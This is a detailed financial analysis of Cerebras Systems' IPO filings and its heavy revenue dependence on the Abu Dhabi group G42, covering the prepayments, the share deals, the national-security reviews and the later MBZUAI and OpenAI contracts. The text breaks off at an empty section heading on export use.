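# Cerebras's 2024 IPO Filing and Its Dependence on Abu Dhabi's G42

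## Cerebras, G42 and the September 2024 filing

On 30 September 2024 Cerebras Systems, a Californian maker of AI chips, published the prospectus for its planned IPO. The company disclosed under *Risk Factors* that one customer, the Abu Dhabi technology group G42, had accounted for 83% of its revenue in 2023 and 87% in the first half of 2024. G42 had also promised to spend about $1.43 billion more on Cerebras machines and services, and to buy $335 million of Cerebras shares.

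Prospective investors therefore had to assess G42 as well as Cerebras. Cerebras did not go public until May 2026, after a second filing, when it sold 30 million shares at $185 each, according to its lawyers at Latham & Watkins (2026).

### A processor the size of a wafer

Chief executive Andrew Feldman and four former colleagues from the server maker SeaMicro founded Cerebras in 2015. Chipmakers ordinarily print many copies of a circuit on a round silicon wafer and then saw it into separate chips, but Cerebras keeps the wafer whole. The *Business* section of its prospectus describes how the company made this work. While making the wafer, the factory lays connections across the lines where the saw would have run, so that the circuits can exchange data. A piece of silicon this large will also have flaws somewhere, which would cause an ordinary chip to be discarded. Cerebras builds in spare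 cores and wiring so that the processor can shut off a bad spot and route data around it.

The version on sale in 2024, the Wafer-Scale Engine 3 (WSE-3), has 900,000 processing cores and 44 gigabytes of memory on the same silicon. The memory matters most for inference, which means running a finished AI model to answer questions or write text. A language model writes roughly one word at a time, and the hardware must go through the whole model for each word. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) hold most of the model in memory beside the processor, so the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that make it up, have to move to the processor for every word while the cores sit idle. The WSE-3 stores parameters next to its cores, but a model of 70 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes and has to be spread over several wafers.

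During training, when a model is built from data, the parameters instead stay in a separate storage unit and stream onto the wafer as needed. When several wafers share the job, each receives the same parameters and processes its own portion of the data. Programmers do not have to split the model across hundreds of chips, which is a large job on a GPU cluster.

Cerebras states in its *Prospectus Summary* that the WSE-3 has 880 times the on-chip memory of the leading GPU and 7,000 times its memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between memory and cores, but the two ratios appear to use different parts of the GPU's memory. Dividing the WSE-3's 44 gigabytes of on-chip memory by 880 gives 50 megabytes, the size of the small cache on Nvidia's H100. That comparison excludes the H100's 80 gigabytes of main memory, which sit beside the chip. Dividing the WSE-3's bandwidth of 21 petabytes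 per second by 7,000 gives 3 terabytes per second, which is about the speed of the H100's main memory.

The first example of training time that Cerebras offered came from G42. Training a 13-billion-parameter Arabic language model took four days on Cerebras equipment, compared with 68 days on a GPU cluster. Cerebras did not give the size or price of either machine, so the figures do not show what the computing cost.

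Cerebras sells the wafer inside a CS-3, a unit with its own power supply and water cooling. Up to 2,048 of these units can work as one supercomputer. Customers can buy the systems outright, with installation and support, or rent time on machines that Cerebras runs. Since August 2024, they have also been able to send requests to AI models that Cerebras hosts. Hardware brought in $57.1 million of the company's $78.7 million in revenue for 2023. Cerebras lost $127.2 million that year.

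Cerebras competed with Nvidia, which it described as "a dominant market leader", as well as AMD, Intel and the chips that Microsoft and Alphabet design. Nvidia's advantage lies partly in software, because AI developers have written for its CUDA programming platform for years. To compete, Cerebras offers a compiler that translates models written in PyTorch, the usual programming framework for AI, for its wafer. The company still warned investors that potential customers might be unwilling or unable to switch. A young firm selling unfamiliar and expensive machines benefits from one rich buyer who will take the risk. The trade publication The Next Platform, in *Cerebras Needs Wall Street To Expand Beyond One Core Customer*, credited G42 with giving Cerebras "the deep pockets it needed" to produce at scale.

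### G42 and its owners

G42, formally Group 42 Holding Ltd, was founded in 2018. It develops AI and cloud-computing systems for governments and large companies, much of it through subsidiaries. Khazna runs data centres, Core42 sells cloud services, Inception develops AI models, M42 works in health care and Presight works in data analytics. The Next Platform put G42's workforce at more than 22,000. Its chairman is Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and a brother of the country's president. Its chief executive is Peng Xiao.

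In the part of the prospectus that opens with *Dilution*, Cerebras listed G42's owners as of 30 June 2024, on G42's own word:

- Mubadala, an investment company that belongs to the Abu Dhabi government
- Silver Lake, an American private equity firm
- Microsoft
- the Dalio Family Office, which invests the Dalio family's money
- RGH1 Investment SPV, a company in the Royal Group, an Abu Dhabi conglomerate
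- the Kai Foundation, which is incorporated in Abu Dhabi's financial free zone

The list has no percentages, so it doesn't show which of the six controls the group. It also includes no individuals. Tahnoun, G42's controlling shareholder, chairs the Royal Group and presumably holds his stake through it.

G42 is better described as state-linked than state-owned. The Abu Dhabi government owns part of it through Mubadala, whose chief executive sits on G42's board with the chairman of the emirate's Department of Finance. A serving security official chairs the board. But Silver Lake has been an investor since 2021, and in April 2024 Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment that gave its president, Brad Smith, a board seat. American officials were examining a Microsoft partner that was also close to a foreign government and had past ties to Chinese companies.

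### Condor Galaxy

G42 already held a small stake in Cerebras when it became a customer. In the second quarter of 2023 it bought cloud computing time. That summer the two companies signed a framework agreement, and G42 ordered its first cluster, along with several years of data-centre space and operating services. It ordered two more clusters in the last quarter of the year.

The public knew these machines as Condor Galaxy. In July 2023 the companies announced Condor Galaxy 1, the first of up to nine, at a price of around $100 million. It has 54 million cores and a speed of 4 exaflops, or four billion billion arithmetic operations per second. The core count is consistent with the order Cerebras first described to regulators, which was for 64 of its older CS-2 systems with 850,000 cores each, or 54.4 million in total. Condor Galaxy 2, a similar machine, followed in November 2023. In March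 2024 the companies broke ground on Condor Galaxy 3, a machine with 64 of the newer CS-3 systems and a speed of 8 exaflops, which Cerebras advertised as double the performance at the same power and cost.

G42, Cerebras's largest customer, used the clusters to train its own models. It also owns the Condor Galaxy Cloud, through which Cerebras sells computing time to other customers.

Rules announced in October 2023 required an export licence from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security to ship components of Cerebras's products to the UAE. Cerebras had obtained a licence to send CS-2 systems to G42 in the UAE, but had not needed it because every system G42 had bought or ordered was in the United States or due to go there.

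### What an S-1 has to contain

An S-1 is the registration statement that a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before it sells shares to the public. It includes the prospectus for investors. Private companies in the United States can keep most of their finances confidential, but in an S-1 they must disclose audited accounts, dealings with their own large shareholders, and anything else that would matter to a buyer. Cerebras was an "emerging growth company", a status for firms with less than $1.235 billion in annual revenue, so it needed to present only two years of audited accounts. Its audited figures begin in 2022, the year before G42's large orders.

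These duties extend to customer concentration, the share of a company's revenue that comes from its largest customers. SEC rules require a company to describe any material dependence on particular customers, and US accounting standards require it to report, but not to name, each customer that brings in a tenth of revenue or more. Cerebras kept several clients anonymous in its prospectus, including "a leading pharmaceutical company" and "a major U.S. healthcare provider", and of the four customers who owed it the most at the end of 2023, it identified only G42. It could hardly have kept G42 anonymous, because investors cannot judge a business that draws five-sixths of its revenue from one buyer without knowing who the buyer is, and G42 was also about to become a large shareholder.

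The percentages are based on whom Cerebras billed. In its confidential drafts, the company defined "customers" in the audited accounts as the parties it bills directly. A laboratory that rented time on G42's cloud would therefore have added to G42's share of revenue without being counted as a Cerebras customer.

In the risk factors section, a company describes what could go wrong for people who buy its shares. These warnings also protect the company, which can point to them if shareholders later sue, so its lawyers have a reason to be thorough. Many of the entries would apply to any young chip firm, and none is a forecast. The entry on G42 is more specific than most and includes the two revenue percentages near the top. In it, Cerebras warned that G42 might need less computing, buy from competitors, become unable or unwilling to perform its contracts, or face new laws where it operates. In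 a separate entry, Cerebras warned that it could have trouble forecasting its own revenue because it depended on one customer.

### From first draft to publication

A company may send the SEC confidential drafts of its IPO filing, receive the staff's comments and publish later. Cerebras submitted its first draft on 17 June 2024. On 31 July, Cerebras (2024) announced the submission in a short notice without financial information. The company submitted its third draft on 29 August and filed publicly on 30 September.

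The first draft, Cerebras' *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2024) from June, already included the 83% figure. By the third draft, Cerebras (2024) had added an account of who G42 was and who owned it, as well as the May 2024 purchase agreement, which contains the $1.43 billion commitment. The table compares the management discussion, where executives explain the results, across the three versions.

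| | 17 June | 29 August | 30 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| G42's share of 2023 revenue | 83% | 83% | 83% |
| Results for the first half of 2024 | Blank | Given | Given |
| G42's business and owners | Absent | Given | Given |
| May 2024 purchase agreement | Absent | Given | Given, with an Abu Dhabi university taking on $350 million of it |
| Size of G42's first cluster | 64 CS-2 systems | 64 "CS systems" | No number |
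| Shares G42 would receive if it bought after the listing | Common stock | Common stock | Class N stock, which has no votes |
| Regulatory approval of the share purchase | Required | Required | No longer mentioned |

The half-year had not ended in June, which explains the blank results in that month's draft. The missing purchase agreement is harder to explain, because Cerebras had signed it in May and it was worth about 18 times the company's 2023 revenue. SEC staff may have asked Cerebras to add the agreement and the details of G42's ownership, but the drafts do not show who prompted the additions.

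Between August and September 2024, the text dropped a reference to approval by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign investments for national-security risk under the supervision of an assistant Treasury secretary (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Cerebras and G42 rewrote their share agreement that September. The published version commits G42 to buying non-voting shares by 15 April 2025.

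Cerebras (2024) announced the public filing and named the Nasdaq exchange, the ticker symbol CBRS, and Citigroup and Barclays as the lead banks. It had not yet decided how many shares to offer or at what price, and it could not sell any until the SEC declared the registration effective. The SEC never did so, and a year later the company asked to withdraw the registration, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *AI Computing, Chip Startup Cerebras Withdraws IPO Registration* (2025).

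## What G42 bought and paid for in advance

Cerebras earned nothing from G42 in 2022, but by the first half of 2024 G42 accounted for almost seven-eighths of its revenue. The figures below come from the management discussion that follows *Dilution* in the 2024 prospectus. The last column shows revenue excluding G42.

| Period | Total revenue | G42 | G42's share | All other customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
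| 2022 | $24.6m | none | 0% | $24.6m |
| First half of 2023 | $8.7m | $3.7m | 43% | $5.0m |
| Full year 2023 | $78.7m | $65.1m | 83% | $13.6m |
| First half of 2024 | $136.4m | $119.1m | 87% | $17.3m |

Total revenue more than tripled in 2023, but sales to customers other than G42 fell by 45%. Those customers' hardware purchases fell from $15.6 million in 2022 to $2.6 million in 2023, while their spending on services rose from $9.0 million to $10.9 million.

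Revenue from customers other than G42 recovered in the first half of 2024 and was already higher than in all of 2023. Most of the recovery was again in services. G42 accounted for 97% of hardware revenue and 56% of services revenue in those six months, so Cerebras sold only about $3 million of hardware to other customers. Weak demand could explain this, and so could short supply, because Cerebras had given G42 access to a large part of its early production.

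G42 paid less per machine because it bought in volume. Gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making and delivering the product, fell from 52.8% in the second quarter of 2023 to 31.3% in the third, when Cerebras began to record large sales to G42. The company attributed the drop to a volume discount on one large order. In the first half of 2024, Cerebras gave G42 a larger discount in exchange for a big fixed-price order. Gross margin for the half was 41.1%, down from 50.5% a year earlier, which Cerebras attributed mainly to the shift from services to hardware and also to the discount. Even with the discount, hardware earned a gross margin of about 36%, up from 20% in 2023, partly because components were cheaper.

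### The commitments of 2024

Between April and September 2024, Cerebras signed several more deals with G42 and its nominee. The amounts overlap, so adding them would overstate what G42 had promised.

In the April agreement, G42 said that it or an affiliate intended to order at least $300 million of computing equipment and services. It paid the $300 million in May, before placing the orders, so that Cerebras could pay the suppliers who make its machines. If G42 never placed the orders, it could demand back any money Cerebras had not yet paid to suppliers, and it would take over the rights to any inventory bought with the rest.

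The May 2024 purchase agreement was firmer and much larger. G42 had to buy, or have someone else buy, about $1.43 billion of systems, installation and support. It had to pay the full amount before 28 February 2025 and sign binding orders for the same total. Cerebras accepted limits on its pricing for G42 until the end of 2025. G42 also told Cerebras that any other buyer it brought in would pay G42 or an affiliate to run the machines, in buildings that G42 or its affiliates leased.

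G42 placed its first order under this agreement in July, for $178.7 million. Cerebras also agreed to operate some of the systems it had already sold to G42. The fees came out of the $300 million Cerebras was holding, and the July order counted towards the $1.43 billion as well. Some of the April money therefore counted towards the May commitment.

In September, Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), a research and graduate university in Abu Dhabi, agreed to buy $350 million of the $1.43 billion. It paid the full $350 million that month. Its purchase reduced the amount G42 had to buy directly and left the total unchanged. When Cerebras published the prospectus, the amount still to come was:

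$1,430 million − $178.7 million − $350 million ≈ $901 million

That was more than 11 times the company's revenue for 2023, and it was due in cash within five months.

### Cash from a loss-making half-year

Cerebras usually gives customers 30 to 60 days to pay after invoicing them. When a customer prepays, Cerebras records the cash as a customer deposit, which is a liability, and recognizes it as revenue only as it delivers the goods or services.

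G42's $300 million prepayment accounts for nearly all of the $311.8 million in cash that Cerebras's operations brought in during the first half of 2024, when the company reported a net loss of $66.6 million. The loss included two large expenses that used no cash, $32.3 million of pay in shares and a $30.3 million accounting charge on a promised share sale. Advance payments for support services and similar items brought in another $29.7 million, while Cerebras spent $33.9 million building up its inventory. Without the G42 prepayment, operations would have brought in about $12 million, compared with the $70.2 million they used in the same months of 2023.

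Cerebras could not freely spend much of the new cash. It held $472.5 million in cash and investments at the end of June 2024, but $263.0 million of that was restricted, mainly because of G42's prepayments. That left $209.5 million for a company that had incurred $97.8 million in operating expenses in six months.

Cerebras argued that the advance payments had helped it grow by reducing its need for working capital, the money a manufacturer ties up in parts and unfinished machines before customers pay, and that G42 got early access to its output in return. The argument has considerable merit, because a company selling its first large clusters has to pay suppliers long before it can send a final bill. Cerebras had done so without any debt, and in the second quarter of 2024 its operating loss was only $0.9 million before the cost of paying staff in shares.

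But the same arrangement made a break with G42 more dangerous, because Cerebras would lose its main buyer and its main source of working capital at the same time. Its remaining business had brought in $17.3 million in half a year.

### MBZUAI takes over as the largest customer

G42 accounted for 85% of Cerebras's revenue in 2024 and 24% in 2025, according to the prospectus for the company's completed listing in May 2026. MBZUAI accounted for 62% in 2025.

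G42's purchases fell from about $247 million to $122 million, while MBZUAI bought about $316 million. Together they made up 86% of revenue, one percentage point more than G42 alone in the previous year. All other customers spent about $71 million, up from $44 million, but total revenue grew faster, from $290.3 million to $510.0 million, so their share fell from 15% to 14%.

MBZUAI was also doubtful as a second customer. It became one by taking over part of G42's commitment, and G42 would run the machines for a fee. Cerebras disclosed that the two are each other's related parties under US accounting standards, which means they are linked by control or significant influence. A change in American policy towards the United Arab Emirates, or in Abu Dhabi's spending on AI, could affect both. The university did pay its own $350 million, which gave Cerebras some protection if G42 alone ran short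 of money. Otherwise, Cerebras had replaced one dominant customer with another. G42 owed 91.0% of Cerebras's unpaid invoices by value at the end of 2024, and MBZUAI owed 77.9% a year later.

In its report for the first quarter of 2026, Cerebras listed an unnamed "Customer A" with 63% of revenue, up from 24% a year earlier, and a "Customer B" with 11%, down from 64%. It said the two were related. Customer A's share of unpaid invoices at the end of 2025 matches MBZUAI's, so Customer B is almost certainly G42.

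In that report's regional breakdown, Cerebras assigns revenue to the place where it bills the customer. It recorded only $24.6 million from Europe, the Middle East and Africa in the first quarter of 2025, although G42's 64% share of revenue came to about $64 million. Most of G42's purchases must therefore have counted as revenue from the United States or, in very small part, elsewhere. Revenue from Europe, the Middle East and Africa rose to $123.2 million in the first quarter of 2026 as MBZUAI's purchases grew. Cerebras had depended on Abu Dhabi all along, so this increase does not represent a sudden move into the Middle East.

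The later figures also give a rough measure of progress on the $1.43 billion commitment. G42 and MBZUAI generated about $710 million of revenue for Cerebras between July 2024 and March 2026. Even if all of it came under the May 2024 purchase agreement, only about half of the commitment had become revenue by March 2026, more than a year after the deadline for prepaying the full amount. Revenue doesn't show how much cash Cerebras had received, since it could have been holding prepayments for machines or support it had yet to deliver.

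### How analysts read the concentration

Commentators disagreed about whether the 2026 filing had dealt with the problem. Jan-Erik Asplund, in Sacra's *OpenAI's side chip*, linked the withdrawal of the first listing to regulatory scrutiny and concern about G42's share of revenue, and thought Cerebras had returned with a cleaner story for investors. TechInsights' *Cerebras S-1, Episode Two* (2026) called customer concentration a significant, unaddressed risk. TechInsights had the stronger argument on past revenue, given the 86%, while the case for a cleaner story depended on contracts that had hardly begun to produce sales.

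Tom's Hardware's *Cerebras files for IPO* called Cerebras's growth fragile because it depended on a handful of large projects, whereas AMD and Nvidia tend to have more diversified repeat business.

Nvidia also relied on a few large customers. In the quarter to July 2024, four direct customers accounted for 46% of its revenue. An investor could reasonably conclude that all large suppliers of AI hardware depend on a few very rich buyers, and that Cerebras was an early and extreme case.

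The comparison with Nvidia is still weak. None of Nvidia's four customers came close to G42's 87%. Nvidia's direct customers also include server makers and distributors, so one large customer may represent demand from many separate users. Nvidia could have lost any one of the four and remained highly profitable, whereas without G42, Cerebras's revenue would have covered less than a fifth of its operating expenses.

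### The OpenAI contract

The largest change to this picture came in December 2025, when Cerebras agreed to supply OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, with 750 megawatts of computing capacity for inference. The size of AI data centres is commonly stated in megawatts, a measure of the electricity available to the machines. When the companies announced the deal in January 2026, people familiar with it put its value at more than $10 billion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Signs $10 Billion Deal With Cerebras for AI Computing* (2026). By May, Cerebras valued it at more than $20 billion. OpenAI can buy a further 1.25 gigawatts, for delivery by the end of 2030.

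Like G42, OpenAI provided money early, lending Cerebras $1.0 billion at 6% interest in January 2026 to help it build the capacity. Repayment is due to start after Cerebras delivers the last part of the first 250 megawatts, and to run for three years. But in the first quarter, Cerebras had already deducted $21.6 million of billed amounts from the loan balance, much as it had deducted G42's fees from the April 2024 prepayment.

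OpenAI can end some or all of the contract if Cerebras delivers capacity late or its service fails too often. If the contract ends for any reason other than an uncured material breach by OpenAI, Cerebras may have to repay the outstanding loan immediately, with interest. Cerebras has also agreed not to sell certain products and services to certain named competitors of OpenAI. It was trying to reduce its dependence on one buyer, and it warned in its prospectus that such exclusivity terms could limit its ability to diversify its customer base.

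Cerebras also takes on more of the work under this contract. Under the May 2024 purchase agreement, machines for any other buyer that G42 brought in would go into buildings leased by G42 or its affiliates. For OpenAI, Cerebras has to find and run the data centres itself. The cost of this soon hurt the company's shares, which fell by about 10% in June 2026 after its first quarterly results as a listed company, although revenue had nearly doubled to $193.4 million. *Cerebras stock falls as a building shortage bites* (Dina, 2026) traced the fall to a forecast of lower margins, which Cerebras blamed on a lack of data-centre space.

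OpenAI brought in $16.9 million in that first quarter, about 9% of revenue, while the two Abu Dhabi customers still brought in 74%. At the end of March 2026, however, Cerebras had $25.0 billion of contracted revenue still to earn, and it attributed a significant amount of this to OpenAI. If most of the $20 billion contract is in that figure, OpenAI's share is around four-fifths, close to G42's share of sales in 2023. Cerebras expected to earn only 16% of the total, or about $4 billion, by March 2028, which would still be a large increase on its 2025 revenue of $510 million.

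With its second-quarter results, Cerebras (2026) raised its forecast of 2026 core revenue, an adjusted figure, to between $880 million and $890 million. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cerebras Systems CBRS Q3 2026* (2026) reported that the company raised it again in November, to between $940 million and $960 million. Third-quarter revenue under standard accounting rules was $210.8 million, up 55% from a year earlier, after a deduction of $36.4 million for share warrants issued to customers. Cloud and other services grew by 265% to $141.9 million, while hardware fell from $96.8 million to $68.9 million. Hardware had made up 76% of revenue in the first half of 2024, nearly all of it from G42. By the third quarter of 2026 it made up a third, which suggests that the Abu Dhabi customers' share was finally falling.

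The shares rose 17% on those results and a deal with Microsoft, according to *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock* (Wheatley, 2026). On 5 December, Prior wrote in *OpenAI Spending Worries Overshadow Cerebras* (2026) that a single customer relationship, now with OpenAI, was again affecting the share price more than any big technology partnership announced that month.

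## The shares G42 agreed to buy

G42 acquired its early stake in Cerebras in November 2021, when an affiliate paid about $40.0 million for 1,441,711 preferred shares at $27.74 each, roughly 1% of the company. Private companies commonly sell preferred shares to investors, and these shares convert to common stock when the company lists.

Alpha Wave Ventures led that funding round along with the Abu Dhabi Growth Fund, according to Fenwick, the law firm that represented Cerebras. Fenwick did not mention G42. Some press reports and social-media posts have said that G42 led the round or was among Cerebras's biggest investors, and the presence of another Abu Dhabi investor may explain the confusion. G42 supplied about 16% of the $254.4 million raised, four times as much as either Altimeter or Coatue, but its stake in the whole company was small. In September 2024 Foundation Capital held 15.3 million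 shares and Benchmark 14.4 million, each about ten times G42's holding.

In its list of shareholders, Cerebras named Sheikh Tahnoun as the ultimate beneficial owner of G42's Cerebras shares, including those G42 had yet to buy. He alone could vote and sell them, even though Microsoft and Silver Lake owned parts of G42.

### 22.9 million shares at $14.66

In May 2024, the same month as the $1.43 billion purchase agreement, G42 also agreed to buy 22,851,296 new Cerebras shares for $335.0 million, or $14.66 each. The final terms gave it until 15 April 2025 to buy them. Unlike G42's prepayments, this money would not have obliged Cerebras to deliver any machines.

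The price was 47% below what G42 had paid in 2021. If the purchase had gone through, G42's average cost would have fallen to $15.44 a share. Much of the fall in price had happened by August 2022, when Cerebras bought back common shares at $16.75 and sold the same number to an existing investor at the same price. This suggests that the lower price was not only a favour to a large customer, though the comparison is rough because common shares usually sell for less than preferred ones.

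Other investors also paid $14.66 a share in 2024. Some bought $40.0 million of shares in July and August, and Alpha Wave bought another $45.0 million in September. Alpha Wave's purchase is imperfect evidence of an independent price, because the Abu Dhabi firm Lunate is a partner in the company that controls Alpha Wave's main Cerebras fund. The July and August purchases are better evidence, although Cerebras did not name the buyers.

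By the time Cerebras filed publicly, $14.66 a share looked cheap. EnterpriseAM, a Middle Eastern business publication, cited a Bloomberg report that Cerebras might list at a valuation of $7 billion to $8 billion. At $7 billion, the roughly 157 million shares counted below would be worth about $45 each. Employee stock options and the new shares sold in the listing would have lowered that figure, but probably not close to $14.66.

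Cerebras left blank the percentage of the company that G42 would own. The share counts in its 2024 prospectus allow an estimate:

| Shares | Number |
|---|---|
| Common stock at 30 June 2024 | 51,177,237 |
| Common stock from converting all preferred shares and one small warrant | 82,899,159 |
| New shares for G42 | 22,851,296 |
| Total | 156,927,692 |

With the 1,441,711 shares it already had, G42 would have held 24.3 million, or about 15.5% of Cerebras. This estimate leaves out employee stock options, stock awards and the shares Cerebras planned to sell to the public, all of which would reduce the percentage. If Cerebras had sold 25 million shares in the listing, for example, G42 would have owned about 13%. It would still have been the largest shareholder, well ahead of Foundation Capital.

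### A discount for very large orders

The same agreement gave G42 an option to buy more shares if it placed very large new orders. Cerebras set out the terms in the filing's *Dilution* section, which covers matters that could reduce new investors' share of the company.

To earn the option, G42 or buyers acting at its direction had to place a single purchase order for more than $500 million of computing clusters. Orders could count up to a total of just under $5 billion, excluding the $1.43 billion that G42 had already promised to spend. The option would expire if G42 had not reached the threshold by 31 December 2025.

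G42 could then spend an amount equal to 10% of the qualifying orders on Cerebras shares, at a 17.5% discount. After a listing, the starting point for the discount would be the average closing price over the 30 days before G42 reached the threshold. Suppose that G42 ordered $500 million of equipment, just enough to qualify, and that the average price was $20:

- G42 could spend 10% of $500 million, or $50 million.
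- It would pay $20 × 0.825 = $16.50 a share.
- It would receive $50 million ÷ $16.50 ≈ 3.03 million shares.

At $20 each, those shares would be worth $60.6 million, $10.6 million more than G42 paid. That is about 2.1% of the order, and the percentage is the same at any average share price:

0.10 × (1 ÷ 0.825 − 1) ≈ 0.021

The option therefore works like a rebate of about 2%, paid in shares, except that G42 must invest $50 million to receive it. On the maximum $5 billion of orders, the discount would be worth about $106 million.

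The rebate could become much larger, because the price is fixed before the market has fully reacted to the order. If news of a $500 million order lifted the shares from $20 to $30, G42 could still buy at $16.50, gaining about $41 million, or 8% of the order. If the shares fell below $16.50, G42 could decline to buy.

Before a listing, the discount would instead apply to the latest arm's-length sale of preferred stock, excluding the shares sold at $14.66. When Cerebras filed in 2024, the latest such sale was the 2021 round, so the option price would have been $22.89, well above the price in the main share purchase. G42 would have had little reason to use the option until Cerebras listed or became considerably more valuable.

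### From voting to non-voting shares

Cerebras first planned to sell G42 voting shares. In its confidential draft of 29 August 2024, Cerebras described a single class of common stock and one series of preferred stock for G42 and the other investors. G42's purchase needed approval from the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS). If CFIUS had not approved it by 28 February 2025, Cerebras would create equivalent non-voting shares for G42. Those shares would become convertible into voting stock only if CFIUS later gave its approval.

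The September rewrite made non-voting shares the main plan. G42 would receive a separate series of non-voting preferred stock, or Class N common stock if it bought after the listing. Other investors kept their voting rights. Cerebras argued that CFIUS had no authority over G42's purchase of non-voting shares.

The change mostly delayed G42's voting rights. Holders could convert Class N shares into voting Class A shares whenever they chose, and G42 had promised only to wait until 31 July 2025, three and a half months after its deadline for buying the shares. According to Cerebras's summary of the new terms, conversion no longer depended on CFIUS approval. Before converting, G42 would have had about 1% of the votes, from its 2021 shares. Converting could have raised this to about 15.5%, on the same estimate as before. Cerebras also agreed to give G42 the same registration rights as its large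 venture investors, including the right to demand that the company register their shares for public sale.

If the US government blocked even the non-voting shares, the agreement required the companies to use "reasonable best efforts" to agree on what Cerebras called an Alternative Economic Position. This arrangement would imitate the payments G42 would have made and received as a shareholder, without giving it the shares. For example, G42 might pay $335 million under a contract and later receive whatever the shares would have sold for. Cerebras disclosed that the companies had not discussed what form the arrangement might take and might never agree on one. G42 therefore had a right to negotiate but no right to a particular sum.

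### When a customer is also a shareholder

A supplier that sells cheap shares to a customer can make its sales look stronger than they are. The customer may accept a higher price for the machines because it expects to make up the difference on the shares. It may also order more than it needs, since raising the supplier's sales raises the value of its own stake.

The second incentive could have been considerable for G42. A $7 billion valuation would have been about 26 times Cerebras's annual revenue, estimated by doubling its sales from the first half of 2024. If investors had valued additional sales at the same multiple, a 15.5% shareholder would have gained about $4 on paper for every extra dollar of yearly orders.

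That calculation probably exaggerates the temptation. Investors could see that G42 was behind most of the revenue, and would presumably have put a lower value on sales to a large shareholder. G42 would also have had to spend money long before it could sell any shares. And it had a use for the machines, because it trained its own models on them and rented out computing time.

Under these agreements, G42 paid Cerebras for the machines and would have paid it again for the shares. Cerebras did not lend or invest money that G42 could return as revenue. The option's 2% rebate was much smaller than the volume discounts G42 already received, which reduced reported revenue in the ordinary way.

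The objection is harder to dismiss for the $335 million purchase. G42 agreed to it in the same month as the $1.43 billion of orders, and the shares soon appeared to be worth much more than $14.66 each. Cerebras described its dealings with large shareholders, including G42, as comparable to arm's-length terms, but a company is hardly a neutral judge of its own deals. Cerebras also recorded a $30.3 million charge for the promised sale of these cheap shares. The half-year accounts printed after *Underwriting* list the charge below the operating loss, so it reduced neither revenue nor gross margin, and an investor looking only at sales growth would have missed it.

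### How the promise produced a profit

The charge arose because Cerebras had promised to sell shares later at a fixed price, which is called a forward contract. If a share is worth $20 when the company has to sell it for $14.66, the promise costs the other shareholders $5.34. Cerebras recorded the estimated cost as a liability and updated it as its share value changed. An increase in the liability counted as a loss, although no cash left the company.

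At the end of June 2024 the liability was $30.3 million. If all of it related to G42's 22.9 million shares, that was about $1.33 a share, which implies that Cerebras then valued its stock at around $16. The cost rose steeply in the second half of the year. In its April 2026 filing, Cerebras reported a net loss of $481.6 million for 2024, or $21.8 million excluding employee stock pay and changes in the forward contract's value. Those two items therefore accounted for $459.8 million of the loss, compared with $62.7 million in the first half.

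The removal of the liability in 2025 gave Cerebras a non-cash gain of $363.3 million. Press accounts of that year's profit differ, but the prospectus reports net income of $237.8 million. Without the gain, Cerebras would have lost about $125.5 million before any effect on tax. The company's own adjusted figure, which also excludes employee stock pay, was a loss of $75.7 million. Net results improved by more than $700 million between 2024 and 2025, much of it because the liability first grew and was then removed.

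G42 almost certainly never received the shares. If Cerebras had delivered them, it would normally have moved the liability into the recorded value of its stock, without reporting a gain of this size. *Principal Stockholders* in the April 2026 filing also supports this. Cerebras had no Class N stock outstanding on 31 March 2026, even after allowing for the conversion of its preferred shares, and G42 was not among the holders of more than 5%.

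G42 would have been on that list if it had owned all 24.3 million shares. Cerebras stated on the cover of its final prospectus that existing holders' Class B shares, with 20 votes each, would carry about 99.2% of the votes after the listing. The 30 million shares sold to the public had one vote each. These figures imply roughly 186 million Class B shares, so G42's 24.3 million would have been about 13% of that number.

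G42 missed a large gain by not buying the 22.9 million shares. It had agreed to pay $335 million for them, and at the listing price of $185 they would have been worth $4.2 billion, assuming no share split in the meantime. Cerebras's other shareholders avoided the dilution the purchase would have caused.

G42's remaining stake in 2026 was at most 5%. If it kept its 2021 shares and bought no others, it owned less than 1% of the listed company, worth about $267 million. Those 1.44 million shares would have become Class B stock with 28.8 million votes, almost as many votes as all the shares sold to the public had combined.

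Cerebras again used shares to reward a customer when it signed OpenAI. It granted OpenAI a warrant, a right to acquire shares on set terms, covering about 33.4 million shares that OpenAI earns through its purchases, nearly 50% more than G42 had agreed to buy. At $185 each, the shares would be worth about $6.2 billion before subtracting what OpenAI must pay for them. If the initial OpenAI contract of just over $20 billion were enough to earn the whole warrant, the shares would be worth up to 30% of the contract's value, while the comparable benefit in the G42 option was about 2% of new orders. The concern about sales to shareholders therefore applies more strongly to OpenAI than it did to G42.

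## The national-security review and the delayed listing

G42's dealings with Cerebras were subject to export controls on the machines, run by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, and to review of the shares by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS). In September 2024, Cerebras maintained that it needed neither approval because G42's machines were staying in the United States and G42's new shares would be non-voting.

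### Export licences and where the machines went

The October 2023 rules required a licence for shipments to three groups of countries, including Country Group D:4, which contains the UAE. Another group, D:5, consists of countries under a US arms embargo, including China. A company based in a D:5 country, or with a parent there, was subject to the licence requirement even if it took delivery in another foreign country. According to Cerebras's 2024 *Risk Factors*, this ownership test did not extend to D:4. Cerebras would therefore have needed a licence to ship to Abu Dhabi, but G42's nationality alone would not have required one for a data centre in France, for example.

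Cerebras's export licence for G42 covered only the CS-2. The licence was of little use by September 2024, because the company had launched the CS-3 and stopped selling the older machine. In its discussion of export controls, Cerebras mentioned no licence for the CS-3, but it warned that the bureau could take a long time to decide on an application or attach conditions that Cerebras or its customer would refuse.

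Cerebras said that G42's systems needed no export licence because they were all in the United States or due to go there. That assurance covered only a small part of the business to come, since G42 itself had ordered about an eighth of the $1.43 billion in the May 2024 purchase agreement. If the buyers wanted the remaining machines in Abu Dhabi, Cerebras would have to apply for new licences for goods that the buyers were due to prepay for by February 2025.

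### Using an American machine from Abu Dhabi

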